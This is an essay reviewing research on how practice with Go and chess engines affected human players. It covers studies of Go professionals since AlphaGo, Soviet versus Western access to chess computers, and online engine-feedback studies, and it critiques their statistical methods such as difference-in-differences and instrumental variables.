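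Professionals' moves barely improved between the two events, but their average loss fell markedly after the second. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an AI when they can observe its reasoning, not just its actions.

The conclusion goes a little further than the data. The tools show numbers and sequences of moves, which are only part of what most people would call reasoning. Professionals could also query the tools at any hour, as often as they liked, which they couldn't do with the published AlphaGo games. Either feature could have produced the gain, as could the passing of time if professionals needed about 18 months to absorb AlphaGo's ideas.

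Shin, Kim and Kim also plotted the average loss over the course of a game, in blocks of ten moves. Quality improved in moves 1 to 50, but the curves for the years before and after AI coincide from move 51 to move 140. A professional game lasts 216 moves on average, so the measured improvement covers less than a quarter of it.

Professionals also have the most to gain in the middle of the game, where losses per move are highest because groups of stones are fighting each other and few positions resemble earlier ones. In the games that Cerioli and colleagues graded, modern professionals made almost no serious errors in the first 40 moves, but about 5 to 10 per cent of their moves between moves 80 and 150 were errors. Years of daily practice with superhuman programs had apparently not changed this part of the game much, at least up to March 2020.

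That does not show that AI has made Go professionals better in general. An improvement confined to the opening could mean that players mainly learned sequences and general principles for the early board, and did not get better at reading out complicated fights. It could also mean that middle-game skill takes longer than two and a half years to improve. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence* cannot distinguish between these explanations because it graded only the first 60 moves, having already concluded that learning was concentrated there.

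### Soldiers without engines

Before-and-after studies usually lack a comparison group that the change did not reach. By 2018 any Go professional with a good computer could practise with a superhuman program, which left hardly any professionals for comparison. Shin, Kim and Kim found a partial comparison group in the South Korean army.

South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Go professionals doing this service live mostly on base, can play in a tournament at most once a month, and have neither the time nor the hardware to study with an engine. The comparison group was players who were serving when AI Go programs appeared and had no access to them for at least six months. The quality of their moves did not improve significantly over time.

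Shin, Kim and Kim then compared the two groups' changes, a method called difference-in-differences. Subtracting the soldiers' change should remove any improvement that both groups made for reasons unrelated to AI, such as better tournaments. After the open-source programs appeared, the average loss per move fell by 0.28 points more for players with access than for the soldiers, with a margin of error from about 0.09 to 0.46. Between AlphaGo's win and the release of Leela Zero, the difference was only 0.08 points, well within the range of chance.

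Over a player's own 25 opening moves, 0.28 percentage points per move adds up to about 7 percentage points of winning chance. This is probably the best available estimate of how access to Go engines affected professionals, because it does not assume that nothing else changed after 2016.

Military service could itself make players worse, however, because soldiers play fewer games and meet fewer strong opponents, with or without engines. The researchers tested this on players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, and found no significant effect. But the test used few observations, and its margin of error allows an effect of about a tenth of a point in one direction or a quarter of a point in the other. Service is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but it could explain part of it.

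Age also complicates the comparison, because the soldiers were all men in their late teens or twenties, while the players with access to AI included teenagers, women and veteran players. If teenagers were improving faster than everyone else for reasons unrelated to AI, the comparison would overstate AI's effect.

### Which professionals gained most

Choi, Kang and colleagues (*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, 2025) graded 749,190 professional moves from the years around the public release of the Go program Leela. They also found that move quality improved most early in the game, when uncertainty is highest. After the release, players chose the program's suggested move more often and made fewer and smaller mistakes.

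Players at all levels improved, but the gains were larger for young players, weaker professionals, and players in countries with more exposure to the program.

The result for countries is useful evidence because there is no reason to expect a general rise in the standard of Go to vary with exposure to a program. The result for weaker players is harder to interpret. A player who loses four points per move has more room to improve than one who loses two, and a cheap engine may also replace the strong study partners that only leading players used to have. Shin, Kim and Kim raised this second possibility in 2020 without testing it. The weaker players were still professionals, so we can't tell from these results what happens to club players.

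Kang, Yoon and Lee (2022) studied the same change in *How AI-based training affected the performance of professional Go players*, when neural engines were already part of professionals' daily training. The move records don't show how much each player trained with an engine, so someone who used one for six hours a day and someone who never opened one both count as having access. The estimates therefore describe the average effect of availability, and the effect of heavy use could be larger.

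### Changes of style

Professionals also changed how they play, which is easier to establish than whether they play better. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found that professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then settled down. The measured quality of play, however, hardly changed until the open-source programs arrived. Perhaps professionals began to imitate AlphaGo's openings at once but could not follow them up correctly until they could analyze them with a program.

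Cerioli and colleagues studied a different aspect of style, which they call strategic tension. Tension is high when one stone may affect several fights at once, and low when the fights on different parts of the board are independent.

They measure a game's tension by treating the board as a network whose nodes are the groups of stones and the areas that neither side controls yet. KataGo estimates who will end up with each point, first for the actual position and then with a stone added at a random spot. If the extra stone changes the prospects of two nodes together, the link between them is strong, and more so if they are close to each other. The largest eigenvalue of the table of links summarises how far a disturbance in one place would spread through the network. The game's tension is the sum of this eigenvalue over the first 200 moves.

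Cerioli and colleagues applied this to professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games from each four-year period. Tension was stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed above its pre-2008 level.

Accounts that begin with AlphaGo don't explain the early start. Cerioli and colleagues connect it with Crazy Stone and other programs from around 2006, which used a new search method. But professionals had little to learn from those programs. In August 2008 MoGo, running on a supercomputer, needed a nine-stone head start to beat a professional, a handicap normally given to beginners. A change that began then more likely came from the players themselves, or from a shift in which players and tournaments dominate the sample. If style was already changing, some of the change after 2016 might have happened without AlphaGo.

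This does not cast the same doubt on the rise in quality, because tension does not measure quality. Beginners' games have the most tension of any human games, since beginners fight at close quarters and leave many weak groups, and tension falls steadily as amateurs improve. The tension results and those of Shin and colleagues together suggest that professionals' style drifted for eight years before 2016 without any visible improvement in their opening moves.

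Cerioli and colleagues see the later rise as a sign that professionals learned from engines to handle more complicated positions. Their own figures make this less certain, because professionals have moved closer to the engines in overall tension but not in how close they play to other stones. Compared with players before 2016, modern professionals play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones, while the tournament programs do the opposite.

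### When the yardstick is also the teacher

Every Go study above grades players with the kind of program they practised with. Leela Zero and KataGo are different programs, but both combine a neural network with a tree search and learned by playing against themselves. If such programs shared a slight preference for one of two equally good opening moves, professionals would copy it in practice, and their grades would rise without any gain in strength.

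The programs are far stronger than any human, so most of their preferences are presumably sound, and a professional who adopts them should on average play better. The quirk would have to be very common to produce a gain of 0.6 points per move. The military comparison does not remove the problem, because players with access to the programs would pick up quirks that soldiers would not. Grading the games with a second engine helps only if that engine has different quirks. When Cerioli and colleagues compared KataGo and Leela Zero on 50 positions, the programs' predictions of who would control which parts of the board largely matched, but a bias shared by similar programs would also produce matching predictions.

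A more important limit of grading moves by engine is that the best move for an engine may not be the best move for a person. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, Praggnanandhaa succeeded with a move that engines rated inferior, which would count as a mistake under this measure. Players who stopped taking such risks would get better grades but might win fewer games.

Game results provide a check that does not depend on the engine's evaluation of individual moves. The ideal test would have professionals play the same unchanged program every year. If they needed smaller handicaps over time, they would have become stronger. No such series of matches exists, but a 2026 match gives some idea of what one might look like.

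### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He lost the first heavily, then won the second by 4½ points and the third by 11½. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called the result a surprising and encouraging sign of human ability.

Shin received a two-stone handicap in every game, so he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. 천 (2026), in the Korean report *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, described the second game, with this handicap, as the first official win by any professional over KataGo. Shin also had far more time. According to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds a move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute while he was thinking.

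The same newspaper valued the two stones at about 17 points of territory, so Shin lost about 12 of those points in the second game and still won. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) put his opening lead in the third game at 18½ points and his winning chance at 99 per cent. He lost about seven points of that lead and finished 11½ points ahead after 221 moves.

The engine's 99 per cent winning chance describes what would happen if both sides played like an engine. In earlier two-stone games, professionals started from positions that engines grade as almost certain wins, yet KataGo beat them overwhelmingly. Before the match, people in the Go world thought Shin would do well to win once.

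Shin's tactics were also suited specifically to defending a lead against a stronger opponent. In the second game he opened with the "flying dagger", a large standard corner sequence, to use up space on the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he avoided fights to protect his lead. Playing the flying dagger relies on the kind of opening knowledge in which professionals have improved most.

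We can't tell from the match whether practice with AI made him stronger, because we don't know what handicap a champion of 2015 would have needed against the same program. Lee Sedol won one game out of five against AlphaGo in 2016 without a handicap, but AlphaGo was a different program, and Ke Jie of China lost all three games to a later version the next year. Repeating the 2026 match in five years, with the same version of KataGo, the same hardware and the same time limits, would be much more informative than the original.

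### Chess moves since 1890

Chess programs overtook club players about twenty years before they overtook champions, so chess has no single turning point like AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol in March 2016. Researchers therefore have to look for changes in how quickly move quality improved over a long period.

*Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) covers the longest period. The researchers compared the moves in more than 24,000 games, played between 1890 and 2014 by world champions and their opponents, with the moves a chess engine rated best. They mainly studied age, and found that performance rises steeply until the early twenties, peaks at around 35 and declines later. Because they graded everyone against the same engine, they could also compare generations, and they found that players born later played better than players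 born earlier had at the same age.

Much of that improvement in chess predates the computer and came through books, coaching and more frequent tournaments, so we would expect some further improvement in the engine era even without engines. In Go, the later rise stands out because move quality had been flat for a long time before 2016, but chess had no such flat period. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that digital training tools may have helped recent generations gain experience earlier, which is plausible, but their data do not record which players used these tools.

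Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) looked for the effect of engines in 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players. Quality rose steadily over four decades among players of all ages, with no distinct period of rapid improvement overall. They had expected it to rise faster in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet spread, and again in the late 2010s, when engines began to use neural networks.

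The exception was the youngest top players, who improved markedly in the late 1990s, when the record for the youngest grandmaster was also falling fastest. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci attribute this improvement to better access to knowledge and computers. Like the age records, the moves alone cannot separate these causes.

The neural engines had no significant effect on the best chess players, whereas in Go, neural programs coincided with the largest change in 66 years. One possible explanation is that elite chess players already had superhuman engines ten years earlier, so the new ones added less, while Go professionals had never had a program stronger than themselves. If so, the chess result shows only the effect of replacing one superhuman engine with a better one, and the first such engine may still have helped.

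### Ratings computed from moves

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, turned move quality into a rating. Their method estimates how likely a player is to choose each available move, depending on how much worse it is than the best one. If the best move has probability p₀, a move that is worse by δ pawns has probability

p = p₀^L, where L = e^((δ/s)^c)

A player with a smaller s notices smaller differences between moves, and a player with a larger c avoids big mistakes more reliably.

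For example, a player with s = 0.1 and c = 0.5 might have a 50 per cent chance of finding the best move in a position. For a move 0.1 pawns worse, δ/s is 1 and L is about 2.7, so the probability that the player chooses it is 0.5 to the power of 2.7, or 15 per cent. For a move 0.4 pawns worse, L is about 7.4 and the probability falls to 0.6 per cent.

Regan and Haworth fitted s and c to large sets of games by players with known Elo ratings, which let them convert move quality to a rating. They then compared players who held the same rating in the late 1970s, the early 1990s and the late 2000s. Move quality was about the same in all three periods, so they concluded that ratings had inflated little or not at all.

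If a rating of 2700 reflected the same quality of play in 1979 and 2009, the growing number of players above 2700 means more people played at that level, and Kasparov's higher peak rating reflects better play than Fischer's. The comparison ends before most of the deflation that Sonas later described, so it can't be used to interpret ratings from the past ten years. It also doesn't show why the players improved.

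The method is less vulnerable than the Go studies to the problem of grading players with the AI they learned from. Players of the 1970s could not have learned from the engine that graded them. If players of the late 2000s had merely copied engine habits that win no games, their moves should have looked too good for their ratings, and they did not. Rating inflation could hide such copying, because it would make players at a given rating weaker while copying made their moves look better, but the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly.

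Regan and Haworth left out the first eight moves of each game because players know them by heart. Today's masters often memorise more than eight, so the data probably still include some memorised moves, and more of them in recent games than in old ones.

Measured error also depends on how difficult the positions are. *Computer Analysis of World Chess Champions* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) used a chess program to grade the champions' moves from the twelfth move onward. José Raúl Capablanca, who held the title from 1921 to 1927, had the lowest average error, but he also tended to steer for simple positions, where mistakes are rarer. A player who seeks complications, or whose opponents have prepared with engines, faces harder decisions and may get worse grades for equally good play. The steady improvement that Bilalić, Graf and Vaci found therefore understates what players have learned if modern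 chess is more complicated than the chess of the 1920s, but overstates it if deep preparation means that players more often reach positions they have already worked out at home.

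## Chess computers in the West and in the Soviet Union

Military service kept a small group of South Korean Go professionals from practising with the new programs. Cold War trade policy limited access to chess computers for a much larger group of players. Home chess computers spread through Western Europe from 1977, but Soviet players could hardly get one until the late 1980s. This was a natural experiment because access depended on outside events, not the players' own choices.

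Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used it to test whether chess computers made people better at chess. They followed more than 20,000 tournament players from the two regions through more than 500,000 games. The effect sizes below come from their March 2023 working paper, an earlier version that covers 1970 to 2000.

### Who could get a chess computer

The first commercial chess computer, the Chess Challenger, went on sale in 1977. Worldwide sales were about 300,000 in 1979 and 1.4 million in 1981. Most of these machines were built only to play chess, and software for ordinary PCs was not significant until 1993. The early models played at amateur level at best, but by the end of the century the strongest on sale had reached grandmaster level.

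After 1979, a Western embargo on electronics made it almost impossible to import chess computers into the Soviet Union, and local industry offered nothing competitive. The first private clubs for chess computers opened there in 1989.

Soviet factories did make some chess computers. A Leningrad company was building one model in 1986, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Elektronika IM*. A collector's account of another model, Chess Computer UK's *Intellect-02*, estimates that about 8,000 were made between 1986 and 1992. The chess program sold with that model in 1988 played exactly like one of the weak early Western machines. If these Soviet computers helped anyone, they made the two regions more alike, which would make the measured effect smaller.

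### How difference-in-differences works

Gaessler and Piezunka used difference-in-differences, the method behind the comparison with the Korean soldiers. The ratings in this example are invented:

| | 1976 | 1985 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western players | 2100 | 2130 | +30 |
| Soviet players | 2200 | 2215 | +15 |

Someone who looked only at 1985 would see that the players without computers were 85 points stronger, and might conclude that computers do harm. Someone who looked only at Western players would credit computers with all 30 points. But Soviet players gained 15 points without computers, perhaps from better books. The method therefore subtracts one change from the other:

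effect = (Western change) − (Soviet change) = 30 − 15 = 15 points

The subtraction is valid only if Western players would also have gained 15 points without computers. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, call this the parallel trends assumption. One group can be stronger throughout, as long as both would have changed by the same amount without computers. If Western players would have gained 25 points anyway because of a boom in tournaments, the computers' true effect is 5 points, but the method still gives 15.

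Nobody can test the assumption directly because it concerns a counterfactual, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. Gaessler and Piezunka estimated the gap between the regions for each year and found no systematic difference in trend before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and the gap widened during the 1980s and closed after 1989. An alternative explanation has to account for why the gap both opened and closed.

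The check on the early years could have missed a real divergence. Roth and colleagues warn that such tests often have too little data to detect one, and the chess data are sparsest in the 1970s.

### How much players improved

Gaessler and Piezunka compared each player's performance across years, adjusting for age and for changes that affected everyone in a given year. They used three measures of performance. One is move quality, measured with Stockfish as the average loss per move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent margins of error, calculated from the working paper's standard errors.

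| Measure | Effect of access | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | +11 points | +5 to +17 |
| Average loss per move | −0.36 centipawns | −0.95 to +0.23 |
| Chance of beating a player from the other region | +6 percentage points | +4 to +8 |

An advantage of 11 rating points is small. By the Elo formula, a player with this advantage over an otherwise equal opponent would score 51.6 points in a hundred games instead of 50.

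The rating result also depends on how well the two regions' ratings can be compared, because ratings do not rise when a whole pool of players improves together. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that Western and Soviet players met often in international tournaments even before 1989, so a real difference in strength could show up in the ratings. But in their technical appendix, they describe Elo, their main measure, as unsuitable for comparing players in different environments.

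Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, studied 3.9 million classical games from before and after autumn 2020, when free engines improved sharply. Ratings hardly changed, but the share of drawn games rose from about 24 to 28 per cent, a level previously typical of stronger players. They estimate that players rated 2000 after the pandemic drew games like players rated 2144 before it. Their data do not include engine use, and the pandemic changed much else, but the results are consistent with a general improvement that ratings did not capture. In the Cold War study, the 11 points would likewise leave out any improvement that both regions shared.

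Move quality does not have this problem, but its estimate is the least certain of the three. It suggests better moves, but the data are also compatible with no change or a slight decline.

The increase in wins is larger than would be expected from the rating gain. Even if every extra win replaced a draw, the increase would correspond to an advantage of about 20 rating points. Part of the difference may arise because the estimate does not adjust for opponents' strength, and the mix of Soviet players whom Westerners met changed when travel became easier.

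### A partner who was always available

Gaessler and Piezunka think the computers helped because good human opponents were scarce. A book can show a player a strong plan, but it cannot respond when the player tries something else. A human opponent can respond but has to be nearby, available and strong enough to be worth playing, whereas a chess computer can respond at any hour.

If this is right, players with few chances to meet opponents should have gained most. Gaessler and Piezunka measured those chances by the number of chess events per player in a player's country over the previous five years. The effect of access was about a quarter smaller where events were more plentiful by one standard deviation. Players with access also entered fewer tournaments, as we would expect if some had attended mainly for practice.

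Both results fit the explanation, but Gaessler and Piezunka acknowledge that the measure is coarse. A country with many events per player may also have better clubs, coaches and libraries, any of which could make a computer less useful.

Gaessler and Piezunka found that the gains were concentrated among players rated below the strongest chess computer on sale at the time. When they repeated the analysis as if the computers had been 250 or 500 rating points stronger, the pattern became much weaker and often disappeared, which suggests that the computers' actual strength mattered.

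Weaker players gained first because the early machines could already beat them, while stronger players gained later. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, compares this to the way a grammar checker helps non-native speakers more than native ones. A similar pattern appeared among Go professionals, although the programs they practised with were stronger than all of them.

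The size of this difference is hard to interpret. Whether a machine counts as stronger than a player depends on the player's rating that year, which is also the outcome under study. A bad year can therefore by itself move a player into the group that the machine outplays.

### Opponents who make mistakes

Gaessler and Piezunka's published article describes computers as an imperfect substitute for people. According to its abstract, players who trained with computers did not learn to exploit typical human mistakes. Unlike a computer, a person can get tired and overlook a simple threat.

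The test used the games between Western and Soviet players. Gaessler and Piezunka counted a move as a blunder if its centipawn loss was in the worst tenth. An opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by about 32 percentage points for players without access to computers and by about 30 points for players with access.

Players with computers exploited blunders nearly as well as the others. The difference is 2.8 points, with a margin of error from about 0.3 to 5.3, so it is too strong to say that they "did not learn to exploit" blunders. They also won more often overall, including in games where the opponent blundered.

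The small difference may not come from their training either. A player who is more likely to win has fewer losses and draws that an opponent's blunder could turn into wins. The machines of the time, particularly the early ones, also made many mistakes, though often of a different kind from a tired person's.

### What else differed between the two regions

The Soviet state ran chess schools and paid trainers. This support biases the comparison if the training got better or worse while Western players were buying computers, but not if it kept Soviet players ahead by a constant amount. In the working paper, the average rating of the Western group that Gaessler and Piezunka examined rose by 7 points between 1980 and 1988, while that of the Soviet group fell by 19. Much of the gap between the regions therefore opened because Soviet ratings fell, which makes a change in Soviet training a real concern.

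The fall could be an effect of computers, because Western players who improve take rating points from Soviet opponents. It could also reflect a decline in Soviet training or a change in who was in the groups. Gaessler and Piezunka describe the groups in their text as players active throughout the 1980s, but the note to their graph describes one group active in 1980 and another active in 1988. If the note is right, weaker newcomers could account for part of the fall.

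The paper's best evidence against explanations of this kind is an analysis that adjusts separately for each region in each year. This removes anything that helped or hurt all of a region's players equally, such as a cut in state funding or an economic crisis. Players whom the machines could outplay still gained more than others, and the difference was almost the same as before. A decline in Soviet training could still explain this if it harmed weaker players more than stronger ones.

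They also compared players' improvement with White and with Black. The early machines always opened the same way when they had the white pieces, so people usually took White themselves when practising. If computers caused the improvement, it should be larger in tournament games played with White. The average loss per move fell by 0.71 centipawns with White and 0.38 with Black, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

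### The end of the Soviet Union

The closing of the gap after 1989 is weaker evidence than its opening. Soviet players gained access to chess computers at about the same time as they gained freedom to travel, foreign prize money and Western books. The state system that had trained them was also falling apart. Any of these changes could have affected their results.

Gaessler and Piezunka repeated the analysis for 1970 to 1988 alone, before any of this happened, and found an effect of 14 points. For 1977 to 2000, when only the Soviet players' access changed, the effect was 9 points. The estimate for the earlier period is more trustworthy, though it is based on only 4,619 players.

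It also avoids a problem with the comparison after 1989. No group was left without computers by then, so the analysis compares Soviet players who had just got them with Western players who had had them for years. Roth and colleagues call such comparisons "forbidden", because the group that already had computers may still be changing in response to them. Suppose Soviet players gained 10 points from their first computers while Western players gained another 10 from newer models. Subtracting one gain from the other would give an estimated effect of zero, although computers had helped the Soviet players.

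Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, tested how often this matters by re-estimating 355 results from 40 papers in two business journals, using methods that avoid the problem. Depending on the method, 18 to 25 per cent of the comparisons changed sign. The disagreements were concentrated in data where subjects enter and leave and no group remains untreated. The chess study was not in his sample, but its data have both features.

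Emigration could also distort the comparison. The study assigns players to a region by country of residence, and many strong players left the Soviet Union around the time it ended. If the database listed a player who moved to Germany in 1991 as German throughout the 1980s, the study would wrongly count him as having had a computer. The working paper reports no separate check on this.

Gaessler and Piezunka checked whether changes in who played tournaments could explain the result. Comparing players with themselves removes the simplest version of this problem. The effect was also 11 points among players active for at least nine years, 11 among those rated 2000 or higher and 13 among those with at least 90 games. None of these checks can detect drift in the rating scale itself, which could happen, for instance, if newcomers to a fast-growing Western list entered with first ratings that were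 too high.

### Access by region

The study records whether chess computers were on sale where a player lived, not whether the player used one. A survey commissioned by a manufacturer in 1987 estimated that West Germany had about 9 million chess players, of whom 1.5 million owned a chess computer and 5.7 million did not want one. Tournament players were probably keener than the average player, but many must have had no computer. If half the Western players practised with computers and only they benefited, an average effect of 11 points across all Western players would mean an average of 22 points per user.

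Measuring access this way avoids the selection effect of comparing owners with non-owners, but it leaves only two groups to compare, however many players each contains. Roth and colleagues recommend calculating the margin of error at the level at which access was decided, which here would be the region. Gaessler and Piezunka calculated it at the level of the player, so an event that affected all Soviet players in 1983 would count as thousands of separate pieces of evidence. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the range of 5 to 17 points.

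### Weaker machines than today's

For most of the period when only Western players had chess computers, the machines were weaker than strong human players. Bilalić and colleagues note that the early models were of little use to elite players. No machine on sale in 1985 could reliably correct a grandmaster's judgement.

The study is therefore evidence about practice partners, not about advice from superhuman AI, which Go professionals had when their opening moves improved after 2017. A modern engine at full strength is a poor sparring partner for almost everyone because it wins every game. It is more useful for showing players better moves.

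The data also include few ordinary learners, since the tournament players in the study were rated about 1800 or higher. Gaessler and Piezunka expect that amateurs gained more, and sooner, because the machines overtook them first, but they did not measure this.

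## Online players who choose to use engine feedback

Some online chess sites record which players used an engine to review their games, information the Soviet comparison lacks. But players choose whether to do this, so a selection effect is likely.

Suppose a site has 2,000 players and its engine feedback has no effect on skill. Half the players are motivated, study chess in other ways too, and gain 100 rating points in a year. The other half play casually and gain 20. Sixty per cent of the motivated players and 10 per cent of the casual ones choose to use the feedback.

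| | Use feedback | Don't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated players (gain 100) | 600 | 400 |
| Casual players (gain 20) | 100 | 900 |
| Average gain | 89 | 45 |

The users' average is (600 × 100 + 100 × 20) / 700, or about 89 points, and the same calculation gives about 45 for the non-users. Anyone who compared the two groups would conclude that the tool adds 44 points, when it adds none. Data on two million players would shrink the margin of error, but the difference would still be 44 points. Comparing motivated users with motivated non-users would give the right answer, zero, but chess sites do not record motivation.

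### Subscribers on Chess.com

Four Stanford students compared the records of 96,000 established Chess.com users from March to October 2024. *New Study Reveals How To Best Improve On Chess.com*, an article by TarjeiJS on the company's own site, reports their results. Beginners who paid for a subscription gained 49 more rating points than those who did not. The difference was 45 points for intermediate players and 33 for advanced players. Intermediate players who used Game Review, the site's engine analysis, gained an average of 31 points.

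The students wrote that they could "confidently conclude" that subscribing improves ratings. The article mentions no adjustment for the likelihood that subscribers are keener than other players. The subscription may well help, but the 45-point gap is about the same size as the one in the example, where the tool was useless.

### Games against bots on Lichess

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, tried to separate the effect of feedback from that of motivation. They studied players on Lichess, a free site where anyone can ask the chess engine Stockfish to review a finished game. The review shows how much advantage each move gained or lost and which move would have been best.

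Lichess publishes whether someone has requested a review of a game, but not whether it was the winner, the loser or a spectator. Riedl and Bogert therefore used only games against bots, which are programs that play on the site under their own accounts. In those games, the request almost certainly came from the human player.

The researchers found 129 bots and kept up to the first 50 rated games each player had against them, which left 403,010 games by 52,251 people. They graded all 70 million moves with Stockfish and used Lichess's formula to turn the grades into an accuracy score from 0 to 100 for each game. The average score was 88.

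Players requested reviews of about 15 per cent of games. Riedl and Bogert estimate that, among the 10,164 players who reviewed some but not all of their games, the chance of a review was 21 per cent after a win or draw and 11 per cent after a loss. Stronger players were more willing than weaker ones to review their losses.

To test whether the reviews helped, Riedl and Bogert compared each player's accuracy across games, with a separate baseline for each player. This removes lasting differences between people, such as talent, but not changes within a person. Someone who becomes keener on chess may both request more reviews and concentrate harder, and the reviews will then seem to have raised their accuracy.

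### The control function method

Riedl and Bogert dealt with such changes with the control function method. It needs an instrument, something that changes how much people use feedback and has no other connection to how well they play.

Suppose the site in the invented example showed a reminder about feedback to a randomly chosen half of its players, and this raised use from 60 to 70 per cent among motivated players and from 10 to 20 per cent among casual ones. Overall, 45 per cent of the reminded players would use feedback, compared with 35 per cent of the others. Both halves would still gain 60 points on average, because feedback does nothing. The reminder would be a good instrument because the extra use it produced was unrelated to motivation.

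The control function method uses an instrument in two steps. In its simplest form, let F be 1 if a player requests a review and 0 if not. The first step predicts F from the instrument and whatever else is known about the player, and records how far the prediction missed:

v = F − predicted F

If v is large, the player requested a review although nothing in the data made it likely, perhaps because they were unusually keen that week. The second step includes v in the equation for later accuracy:

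accuracy = β × F + ρ × v + other known factors

The term with v should absorb the effect of keenness, leaving β as the effect of the review itself. How well this works depends on the quality of the instrument.

Players had seemed reluctant to review their losses, but after the correction they were, if anything, more likely to review a loss than a win. Riedl and Bogert suggest that people lose more and review less when their motivation is low. The correction also changed the result on learning. In the latest version of their paper, retitled *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert conclude that motivation entirely explains the apparent benefits of feedback, and that feedback on average had no effect of its own.

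### How good the instruments are

The correction for feedback uses two instruments. One is whether the player knew about the review feature, which Riedl and Bogert infer from the player's first use of it. This predicts requests extremely well, but largely by definition, since players counted as unaware have not yet requested a review.

Players also choose whether to use engine feedback for the first time. Someone who decides to take chess seriously may start reviewing games with the engine and reading a first chess book in the same week, and their accuracy may rise because of the book. Awareness therefore fails the main requirement of an instrument, which is that it should affect play only through feedback.

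The other instrument, how much other players used reviews on the same day, is more convincing because a player has no control over what strangers do. But it hardly predicts the player's own use of reviews. Its coefficient is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.02, and a common rule of thumb is that the coefficient should be more than three times its standard error. The correction therefore depends mostly on the first instrument, which is harder to defend.

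The direction of this bias is unclear. If people first try reviews when they become keen on chess, the corrected estimate should still be too high, so finding no effect would be stronger evidence that there is none. If they first try reviews when they are playing badly, the estimate would be too low and could hide a real benefit.

The correction for losses has similar problems. Its instruments include the bot's strength and whether the player is new to playing bots. A player who picks a much stronger bot may want a lesson and plan to review the game whatever the result, and a newcomer may not know that reviews exist.

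Even with perfect instruments, we could learn little about serious training from these data. The average player in the sample played about eight games against bots and received a review of roughly one. Only 5 per cent played more than 50, and reaching 50 took 53 days on average. The data exclude reviews of games against people, so a player recorded as never using feedback may have studied all of those games with Stockfish. The result is evidence about whether one or two extra reviews make people play more accurately in the following weeks. Go professionals, by comparison, practised daily for years.

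### Reviewing losses and reviewing wins

The abstract of the 2024 version made the more striking claim that feedback on losses improves later play, feedback on wins harms it, and people mostly ask for feedback on wins. That claim came from estimates that did not correct for selection, in which the average effect of feedback was zero because the two effects cancelled out.

The latest version still includes these uncorrected estimates. Its appendix repeats them for different numbers of games per player, with effects in accuracy points per reviewed game:

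| Games included per player | Each reviewed loss | Each reviewed win |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| First 50 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| First 70 | +0.03 | −0.01 |

Riedl and Bogert describe the three sets of results as substantially the same. The effects do have the same signs in all three, but the benefit of reviewing a loss shrinks by almost three-quarters from the first row to the last. All the effects are also tiny compared with the roughly 6.5 points by which a typical game's accuracy differs from the average.

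Luck could produce this pattern even if reviews taught nothing. Suppose two players each have an underlying accuracy of 88 that never changes. One scores 92, wins, reviews the game and scores 88 in the next, so her accuracy drops four points after she reviews a win. The other scores 84, loses, reviews the game and returns to 88, which looks like a four-point gain from reviewing a loss. This distortion shrinks as more games per player are included, and so do the estimates in the table. The estimates would also shrink if the first few reviews taught the most.

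Riedl and Bogert's model includes the player's current rating, which should remove part of the distortion. But it does not include a count of unreviewed losses, so it cannot separate the effect of studying a loss from the effect of having lost. A better test would compare reviewed and unreviewed losses.

Riedl and Bogert also checked whether people who review games against bots play better against humans. They drew a random sample of 3,000 players and graded about 105,000 games that 2,459 of them played against people. Each reviewed loss against a bot was associated with a gain of 0.15 accuracy points against humans (confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.29). Reviewed wins had no clear effect. This is some evidence that players did not merely learn to beat bots, but the analysis does not correct for selection, and the gain is no longer statistically significant when the model leaves out reviewed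 wins.

They write that reviewing a single loss improved accuracy as much as a rise of one standard deviation in rating, about 300 points. This makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the comparison comes from a model that compares players only with themselves, and a person's rating seldom moves far in 50 games. Between different players in the bot games, a 300-point difference in rating goes with a difference of about 1.4 points in accuracy, nearly ten times the estimated effect of reviewing a loss.

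Another study of Lichess found the opposite pattern. The blogger NDpatzer, in *Science of Chess*, describes a 2026 article by Niko Yiannakoulias on about 2,000 players rated between 1600 and 1800, who played nearly two million fast games in May 2023. Players whose wins had more reviews tended to gain rating points, up to a limit, while reviews of losses made no clear difference. NDpatzer plausibly suggests that in a fast game the loser usually knows which blunder lost the game, but the winner may not know which earlier move made the win possible.

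These were games between people, however, so Yiannakoulias could not tell which player had requested each review. A win may count as reviewed because the losing opponent studied it. He argues that such errors only add noise and make the effect look smaller than it is. That would be right if the errors were random, but losers may be more likely to study some defeats than others, such as a defeat by a player who has just improved a lot.

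His model also adjusts for the share of games each player won. If reviews make players better, they will win more, so the adjustment removes much of the benefit he was trying to measure. Players on a good run may also enjoy looking at their wins, so the rising rating could be causing the reviews. The two studies are designed so differently that neither can settle which games are worth reviewing.

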